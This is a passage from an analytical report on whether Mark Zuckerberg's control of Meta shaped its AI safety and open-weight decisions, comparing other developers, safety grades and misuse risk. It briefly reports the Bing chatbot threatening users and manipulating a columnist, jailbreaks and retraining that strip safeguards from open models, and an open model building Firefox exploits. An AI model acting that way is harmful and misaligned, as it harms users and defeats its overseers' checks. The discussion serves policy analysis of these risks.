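Zuckerberg can postpone a model for a year much more easily than a hired chief executive could, because he wouldn't have to fear for his job and other shareholders would pay most of the cost. A hired chief executive who fell a year behind OpenAI to avoid a danger nobody could see might be fired. The difference is small for short delays. Altman knows he can lose his job, because OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him in 2023, and his company still shelved a model. Job security would help most with a long, costly delay to a model that had no obvious fault.

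Founder control helps only if the founder wants the delay, and it protects him equally well if he refuses. Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, had signed the July statement, but he could not appeal to a board with real power over Zuckerberg. In a widely held company, the directors might at least have asked both men to explain their views, but they probably would not have ordered a slowdown over the objections of a successful chief executive.

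A hired chief executive would also have had a career reason to side with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind once they had supported the idea, because a manager who held out would have taken much of the blame for any later accident. There is perhaps a 55% chance that Meta would have publicly backed Amodei's call in September 2026 under a hired chief executive, and a 20% chance under Zuckerberg without voting control. The chances of a binding commitment to slow down by the end of the year are nearer 10% and 5%. Dispersed ownership would have made Meta a less conspicuous opponent, but the law, investors and Chinese developers would still have been obstacles to an agreement.

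## How other AI developers and their boards have behaved

Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Apple are widely held and develop AI, so their conduct is some guide to what Meta would have done if no one controlled its votes. Founders control Alphabet and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok, in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual arrangements meant to protect a public mission from shareholders' demands for profit.

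The last two columns of the table come from independent assessments. Seven experts graded the safety practices of nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists the same twelve developers in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list does not include IBM or Apple, although IBM signed the same commitment as Meta in May 2024.

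| Company | Who chooses the board | Open-weight releases | Safety policy | Grade, July 2026 | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Dispersed shareholders | Phi, a family of small models | Frontier Governance Framework | – | 18% |
| Amazon | Dispersed shareholders | Ergo (2026) | Frontier Model Safety Framework | – | 18% |
| Nvidia | Dispersed shareholders | Nemotron family | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | – | 16% |
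| IBM | Dispersed shareholders | Granite family | None listed | – | – |
| Apple | Dispersed shareholders | Small research models such as OpenELM | None listed | – | – |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Gemma family; Gemini stays private | Frontier Safety Framework | C | 20% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Llama, Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | D+ | 21% (for its 2025 policy) |
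| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 | Risk Management Framework | F | 16% |
| Anthropic | A trust with no financial stake can choose most directors | None | Responsible Scaling Policy | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation | GPT-2 (2019), gpt-oss (2025) | Preparedness Framework | C | 33% |

The Future of Life Institute has not graded any of the widely held companies, because it mainly chose developers that had deployed the most capable models. Microsoft and Amazon have relied heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, and they are large investors in these companies and sell their models to customers. Microsoft's and Amazon's shareholders have therefore helped pay for frontier AI while leaving many of the hardest safety decisions to companies that are controlled in other ways.

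One rating does include a widely held company, Microsoft. AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave it 3% in July 2025, the same as xAI and slightly less than Meta's 5%. Anthropic came first with 27%.

The grades also differ considerably among founder-controlled companies. Page and Brin are as hard to outvote as Zuckerberg, yet Alphabet's lab, Google DeepMind, got a better grade than Meta, while xAI got a failing one. Alphabet's founders have left daily management to a hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the lab's head, Demis Hassabis, has long worried about AI risk. A lab's leadership may matter as much as shareholder control.

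Meta's grade may partly reflect its open releases. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a developer stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and a company cannot stop them once it has published the weights.

### What the written policies promise

Widely held and founder-controlled companies have almost the same overall policy scores, but Stelling and colleagues also scored four parts of each policy separately.

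| Company | Identifying risks | Setting limits on risk | Reducing risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

All three widely held companies rank above all three founder-controlled ones on governance, which includes who makes decisions, who audits them and how staff can report concerns. If ownership made no difference and every ranking of the six were equally likely, this would happen one time in 20. But the founder-controlled companies all rank above the widely held ones on identifying risks and on setting limits.

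The founders probably lead because their companies are closer to the frontier. A company that trains the most capable models has more reason to work out how those models might help someone make a biological weapon. Microsoft could extend procedures it already had, and its policy refers to independent internal audits and an existing channel for anonymous complaints. The governance gap is the difference most likely to be an effect of ownership, since directors who answer to outside investors usually want such procedures. Age and size explain the gap less convincingly, because Alphabet is about as large and well established as Amazon but has the lowest governance score of the six.

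None of the three widely held companies gives its board a clear role in approving models. Under Amazon's policy, a worrying test result goes to the executive in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. An independent board at Meta could have demanded a vote on dangerous models, but judging by these companies, it would probably have left the decision to management.

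The scores measure what companies promised rather than what they did. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation its policy had led people to expect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, and that some cited competitors as a reason. Founders control two of the four companies and the other two have special governance, so competition is a more likely cause of these changes than share structure.

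### Amazon's Ergo and other open models

On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters for writing software and carrying out long tasks. It was the first open-weight model Amazon had developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured Ergo's distance from the frontier by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of test results. On 3 December Ergo had 323 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. That score made Ergo the best American open-weight model, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024.

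Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo also beat Meta's latest open model, Muse Spark Open, solving 74.2% of the problems in DeepSWE, a public software test, against 56.6%. The gap was larger on private tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, 65.4% to 28.1%, but Amazon chose those tasks.

Amazon had commercial reasons to publish. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American company. Anyone can download Ergo, but Amazon also sells access to it through Bedrock, its online service for AI models. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a faster version on Amazon's own chips that produces 2,200 tokens, or fragments of words, a second, compared with a little over 400 for the standard service. A free model can therefore attract customers for computing power.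 Amazon also had no leading closed model to protect. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), Amazon executive Peter DeSantis conceded that Ergo trails the best models.

Nvidia has a similar motive, because people who run its Nemotron models usually need chips like the ones it sells. Lambert (2026) reports in *Open Language Models* that Nvidia has gone further than most by also publishing much of the training data. IBM gives away its Granite models and earns money from software and consulting. Alphabet, which sells access to Gemini, publishes only the lighter Gemma models. OpenAI also sells access to its best models, and GeekWire reported that gpt-oss, released in August 2025, was the first language model whose weights it had published in more than five years.

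A large open release does not require a controlling founder. Companies tend to publish a model's weights when they earn money from something that goes with the model, and to keep the weights private when they sell the model itself. Meta fits this pattern, since it began withholding its best models around the time it looked for ways to charge for them. A hired chief executive with a good commercial reason might also have released the weights of a large Meta model.

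Meta stands out for its timing. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models has four entries for 2023, two from Meta and two from the French start-up Mistral. Nvidia published a model with 340 billion parameters in June 2024, and Amazon waited until the end of 2026. By then Meta and the Chinese developers had shown that a company could publish powerful models without ruinous lawsuits. This supports the view that a hired chief executive would have been less likely than Zuckerberg to open Llama 2 in July 2023.

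### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and people had to join a waiting list to try it. Within ten days, users had published conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

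Microsoft had received several warnings before it released the Bing chatbot. In 2016 it had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, within a day because users had taught it to write racist messages. It had been testing forerunners of the Bing chatbot in India since late 2020, and in November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving too quickly, because the model needed more training to reduce its strange and inaccurate answers. Microsoft also confirmed to The New York Times in 2024 that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 in India before the two companies' joint safety board reviewed the test.

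Satya Nadella, Microsoft's hired chief executive, had a strong reason to release Bing's AI chatbot quickly. Bing had a tiny share of the search market, and Microsoft told investors that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market would be worth about $2 billion a year. Nadella said in an interview that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". No public evidence suggests that the directors tried to delay the launch or that investors held it against him.

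Google was more cautious at first, even though its founders controlled it. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but gave the public only limited access. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that mistakes could damage the company's reputation and that it had to move more conservatively than a start-up. Google dominated search and had much more to lose than Microsoft. But it opened a chatbot, Bard, to the public six weeks after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot.

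Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot in February 2023 is evidence against the idea that a widely held company will be careful with a product that could embarrass it. Microsoft took the risk because it was behind its competitors, as Meta was when it prepared its companion chatbots. After bad publicity, Microsoft quickly limited each conversation to five exchanges, on 17 February, because long conversations were more likely to go wrong. Meta could not restrict the Llama weights in this way once they were released.

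### Apple's slower course

Apple is the best example of a widely held company that showed restraint. It has spent far less on AI than its rivals. It introduced AI features called Apple Intelligence in June 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT. In January 2025 it suspended AI summaries of news after one falsely attributed to the BBC a report that a murder suspect had shot himself. Two months later it postponed a more capable version of its assistant, Siri. Bloomberg reported that an executive had told staff the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time.

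Apple's caution had limits. It had already advertised the Siri features on television to sell new iPhones, and shareholders sued in June 2025, alleging that the company had misled them about its progress. Engineering problems also caused much of the delay, so Apple had less choice about whether to release the features.

Apple moved slowly on AI, though investors had not asked it to. In July 2025 analysts at LightShed Partners, a research firm, argued that Apple needed a new chief executive because missing out on AI could harm it for years, but the directors kept Tim Cook. A hired chief executive with a good record can therefore resist pressure to speed up, at least while the main business is doing well. Meta's advertising business would have given a hired manager similar freedom, although falling behind in AI was riskier for Meta than for Apple.

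### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back

OpenAI's board has tested its power over a chief executive more openly than the board of any other leading AI developer. In 2023 OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company. Investors in the company, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on who the directors were. Altman, the chief executive, had only his own vote as one of six directors.

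On 17 November 2023, four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples and told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned from the company.

Altman's dismissal lasted less than five days. Investors pressed for his return, and on Monday Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of those four directors left the board.

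The directors had every legal power they needed, and no shareholder could replace them. They still lost, because the company's value depended on a few hundred people who could leave together and had jobs available elsewhere. A one-share, one-vote structure would have given Meta's directors much the same formal power over Zuckerberg, but it would not have given them the support of his staff or investors.

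Meta's directors would have had some advantages over OpenAI's. Most of Meta's income comes from an advertising system that would keep running if its AI researchers resigned, and no rival could absorb its tens of thousands of employees. As directors of a large public company, they would probably also have consulted major shareholders, lined up a successor and given clearer reasons for removing Zuckerberg. But he would have kept 13.5% of the votes and could have campaigned to replace the directors at the next election. Removing him would probably have been easier than OpenAI's experience suggests, but that experience shows why a board would have been very unlikely to try over a single model.

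The episode is weaker evidence about safety. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a somewhat different account in May 2024. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would mean they had no chance to stop it, whatever their legal powers.

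OpenAI has since given its directors a narrower power that may be easier to use. According to Stelling and colleagues, its safety policy lets the board reverse a management decision about a model, and a board committee can demand reports and review decisions. Delaying one release is much less likely to provoke a walkout than dismissing a popular chief executive. A similar rule is probably the most useful measure an independent board at Meta could have adopted.

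### Ownership, business and distance from the frontier

Whether these companies publish model weights depends mostly on what they sell. How willing they are to launch unfinished products depends on how far behind they feel and what they could lose, which is why Microsoft hurried and Apple waited, although both are widely held. How close a company is to the frontier explains whether it has a safety grade and how fully its policies describe catastrophic risks.

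Ownership is more clearly connected to formal governance, and perhaps to how much a company's conduct depends on one person. Founders with secure control have acted very differently. Musk supported a coordinated slowdown while his company failed its safety assessment, Zuckerberg opposed the slowdown while his company scored somewhat better, and Page and Brin left such matters largely to others. But three founder-controlled companies are too few to show that such companies vary more than widely held ones, especially when no widely held company has a grade from the same panel.

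The companies in the table differ in more than ownership. Investors tend to accept unequal votes from founders who already have a record of successful bets, so these founders' companies might have taken more risks under any share structure. The companies' businesses also differ. The most useful comparison would be with a widely held company that combines Meta's kind of advertising business with a frontier AI laboratory, but the table contains none.

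Twitter, though not a leading AI developer, is a rare example of a company that can be compared before and after a change of control. It was widely held until Musk bought it in October 2022. Within weeks he cut about half of the staff, including many who worked on harmful content, and no outside shareholder could object. But the purchase also left Twitter with about $13 billion of debt while advertisers were leaving, so even here it is hard to separate the effect of Musk's control from the need to save money.

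## How much danger turned on these choices

Some of Meta's AI decisions affected people directly. Meta runs its own chatbots, so letting parents turn them off in 2024 would have protected some teenagers immediately. The effect of an open release is harder to judge. A criminal who couldn't get Llama might have used another model, so a board that withheld it might have hurt Meta's business without making anyone safer.

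### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term marginal risk for the harm that open models add, through deliberate misuse, to what closed models and older tools such as web search already allow. For a single release, the comparison should also include other open models:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release – expected harm without it

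Suppose criminals steal $100 million a year with the help of a free model. If they would have stolen $90 million without it, the release adds $10 million a year in theft.

Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone assessing a release to identify a specific threat, then work out how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it. The assessor must then provide evidence of how much the release would add to the risk, judge how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state the assumptions behind the answer. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most studies had not shown how much risk open models added. Joelle Pineau, who had argued inside Meta for opening Llama 2, was one of the 25 authors.

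How much danger an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the larger version on practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Gpt-oss therefore added little to the danger from those open models, though it added much more compared with a world that had no open models.

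If every developer uses its rivals' releases as the baseline for judging risk, each new model can look harmless while the total danger keeps rising. That is a good reason for a safety policy to use a stricter baseline, as Meta's has since April 2026. But any estimate of whether a widely held Meta would have made the world safer has to account for what other developers would have released anyway.

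### What people have done with Llama

The best-documented misuse of Llama took place in China. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that six researchers had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. The six came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. Researchers at AVIC, a state aviation company, had used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare, and another paper described a use of Llama in policing. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* adds that staff at an institute under the arms maker NORINCO had explored using Llama 2 for battle simulations.

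Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its rules, which forbid military uses. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, called such terms "paper tigers" because Meta could not enforce them.

ChatBIT probably gave the army little. Reuters could not confirm what the model could do, and its makers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Pineau called its 100,000 military dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models. She had a reason to play it down, but the published comparison was undemanding. ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, a small chatbot from early 2023 that was itself a modified Llama.

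It is also unclear which Llama model the researchers started from. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but give the release date of the first Llama, and the Jamestown Foundation cites Meta's paper on the first Llama. If the researchers used that model, whose weights leaked within days of its release, a board that withheld Llama 2 would not have stopped them.

Much less is known about ordinary crime. People have retrained thousands of open models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), but researchers struggle to track what happens to a model after its release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. A disaster caused with Llama would probably have come to light, but thousands of small frauds might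 have gone unnoticed because nobody can see what a criminal does with a model on a private computer.

Llama also helped people find faults in AI systems, including those of other companies. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used chatbots derived from the first Llama to find a way around safety training that also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. They told the companies before publishing. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research on safety and on how models work internally requires access to a model's weights. They add that developers of closed models regularly retire old models, which stops other scientists from repeating experiments.

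Defenders can also run an open model on their own machines without sending sensitive data to a supplier. In November 2024, days after the Reuters report, Meta said it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Both countries' armed forces could then use Llama models, though only the American forces had Meta's permission.

### What the newest open models can do

Llama's record is a poor guide to later models, which are far more capable. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the weights of GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested the model on security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developer had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight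 models*. The researchers ran a controlled experiment and did not attack any real users.

GLM-5.3 also did little to stop misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against the protected Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, published the paper. But an outside evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, had a similar result. It found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous cyber and biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

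Stronger safeguards might not have lasted, since people can retrain an open model to remove them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes OpenAI's finding that even versions of gpt-oss retrained for misuse did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. That result is reassuring about gpt-oss, because it lacked the most dangerous abilities, but it would not carry over to a stronger model.

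Z.ai itself helped to write safety guidelines with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI in November 2026. The guidelines, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), recommend a wider margin of safety for open models than for closed ones. They leave out the danger of AI escaping human control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Tse and colleagues also argue that the largest open models mainly help well-resourced attackers, who can afford the hardware and expertise. The Firefox attacks cost $1,000, which suggests that this barrier is already low for some tasks.

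Keeping a model closed can give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. They found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the same tool from the first day.

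### What would have happened without Llama

Other developers soon matched each of Meta's main open releases.

| Meta's release | Comparable open model from another developer | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters (July 2023) | Mistral 7B (September 2023) | 2 months |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters (July 2023) | Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) | 5 months |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (July 2024) | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 5 months |
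| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Chinese models already available | None |

The first two comparisons rely on the tests Mistral published with its models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored the larger models on a scale where the best model of each period gets 100. Llama 3.1 scored 86, and DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The five-month estimate for Llama 3.1 may be too long, because Mistral published a slightly weaker model, Mistral Large 2, one day later. Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open model.

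Llama 2 was also much weaker than the closed models of its time. SemiAnalysis gave the largest version of Llama 2 a score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Llama 2 would have attracted criminals mainly for its privacy and lack of refusals rather than its ability.

Suppose misuse of Llama 2 caused $20 million of harm a month, and criminals would otherwise have waited five months for an equally useful model. Withholding Llama 2 would then have prevented about $100 million of harm, no matter how long people would have used it. The benefits of releasing it are limited in the same way, since safety researchers could also have switched to Mistral's models.

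These estimates assume that other developers would have worked just as fast without Llama, which may be wrong. Llama could have helped them, because they could retrain its weights, copy its design, or follow Meta's example in publishing a strong model.

Retraining Llama was very common for a while. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted new models on Hugging Face that were adapted from existing ones. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. The share of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%. By March 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times and Llama models 476 million times.

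Chinese developers also worried about their dependence on Llama. Mendoza (2024) reported that in early 2024 researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence warned China's premier, Li Qiang, about a serious lack of self-sufficiency, and that domestic companies were said to rely too much on Llama. The month before, The New York Times had claimed that the Chinese start-up 01.AI built its Yi-34B model on Meta's technology. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, answered that the newspaper had misread a technical discussion and that 01.AI had followed common practice. 01.AI had used Llama's design but trained its own weights.

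Meta had described that design in a research paper. If it had published the paper but not the weights, 01.AI could still have copied the design, although nobody outside the company could have retrained the model. A board worried about misuse would probably have allowed the paper, since FAIR had published its research for years.

Mistral owed a good deal to the first Llama, but not to Llama 2. Two of its three founders had worked on the first Llama at Meta, and they started the company in April 2023, three months before Llama 2 came out. Open models as a whole did not depend on one company either. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face downloads of all kinds of model, including image models, and found that the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI had been falling steeply since 2022. Models posted by Meta's own account made up 4.6% of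 downloads over the whole period, excluding automated traffic. That figure understates Llama's importance, because it does not credit Meta with the many versions that other people adapted and posted.

If Meta had kept Llama 2 and all later models closed, open models would perhaps have been three to nine months less advanced at the end of 2024. This rough estimate includes the delays in the table and some lost help and encouragement. The effect would have been much smaller by the end of 2026, when the leading open developers had their own researchers, data and users.

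### How far open models trail closed ones now

The best open-weight models are now Chinese. On the index that Raschka used, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier in early December 2026, with 337 points against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. When Moonshot published the weights in November, the gap was 64 days, slightly less than for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Open models were therefore about as close to the frontier after Meta lost the open-weight lead as they were when Meta held it.

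The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reported that GLM-5.3 had matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, against 171 for the leading models, according to Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026), who caution that some scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

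These gaps may understate the real ones, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

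Even a lead of a few months gave defenders time to find thousands of weaknesses, so a temporary restriction on the best closed models can be useful. This counts against the argument Uren (2026) made in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the progress of open models had made debating such restrictions pointless.

Meta therefore adds little danger by publishing an older model such as Muse Spark Open, but it could add a lot by publishing one ahead of every other open model. Muse Wonder was probably the most consequential case of 2026. If Meta had released its weights in October, everyone might have had a model close to the frontier two or three months sooner, and perhaps even earlier for cyberattacks if it was as strong at them as the leading models. Zuckerberg kept it closed, and an independent board most likely would have too.

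### One decider or a board

Zuckerberg can stop a dangerous release at once without persuading anyone, but he can also make a serious mistake that nobody can correct. Concentrated control could therefore make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, even if founders and boards are equally careful on average.

Suppose Meta develops five dangerous models over several years. A founder's attitude stays the same, so he has a 50% chance of stopping all five and otherwise stops none. A board judges each model afresh and has a 50% chance of stopping each one.

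| | Founder | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of models stopped | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of stopping all five | 50% | 3% |
| Chance of stopping none | 50% | 3% |

Whether the founder or the board is safer depends on how the harm adds up. If society could recover from two or three of these releases but not from all five, the board would be far safer. If any one of them would cause an irreversible disaster, the founder would be safer, because he has a 50% chance of stopping them all and the board has only 3%. People who worry about extinction therefore can't assume that a narrower range of outcomes is better. They would need a board that was right much more often, not just one whose mistakes were spread out.

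A board might be right more often if it caught errors that a founder would miss. The best example is Meta's refusal to add parental controls to its chatbots. But Zuckerberg could hold back the Muse agent without having to justify the delay to investors.

But directors can all make the same mistake. If each of them estimates how dangerous a model is and the board takes the average, the board's typical error is:

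board's error = one director's error × √(r + (1 – r)/n)

Here n is the number of directors and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Meta has eleven directors besides Zuckerberg. If their errors were unrelated, their average estimate would be off by 30% as much as one director's estimate. With a correlation of 0.5 it would be off by 74% as much, and with 0.9 by 95%.

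Directors' judgments would probably be highly correlated, because they would mostly rely on the same briefing from Meta's managers. They would also look at what other companies had done. If the boards of Microsoft, Amazon and a widely held Meta each treated the others' releases as proof that a release was safe, one misjudgement could spread to all three. Hired managers' fear of being wrong alone would make such copying more likely.

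A board could hire its own testers and hear from safety staff without their managers present, which would give it some information that the chief executive had not selected. That would probably improve its decisions more than adding directors would.

### Whether open release reduces danger by spreading power

Supporters of open weights think releasing them can also prevent harm. A company with a closed model decides alone what everyone may do with it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models let other developers set different rules and make users less dependent on a few suppliers. If the greatest danger is that one company or government will control the most powerful AI, Meta would have made the world less safe by keeping Llama closed.

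Closed models also have weaknesses. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) points out that hackers can steal them, insiders can leak them and competitors can imitate them, so a developer cannot always cut off access. The leak of the first Llama is one example.

Critics answer that open release also gives power to dangerous people, and that defenders may gain less from it than attackers. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to fix the software and get the fix to every user. In the Firefox tests, the fix existed but had not yet reached users. This argument is strongest for biological weapons, where a defence such as a vaccine may take months to make and distribute. It is weaker for persuasion or ordinary fraud, where many people already have the means to do harm.

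The two sides also disagree about whether open models make society less fragile. Kapoor and colleagues think that people will adapt them in different ways, so a single fault is less likely to affect everyone. Tse and colleagues worry that many products will be built on a few open models and share their flaws, and that the original developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Qwen's 69% share of new adaptations supports the second view, at least for now.

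That share also shows that open release does not necessarily prevent one company from becoming dominant, though it does limit what the company can do with its position. When Meta stopped publishing its best models, Llama users kept the versions they had but had to turn to other developers for anything better.
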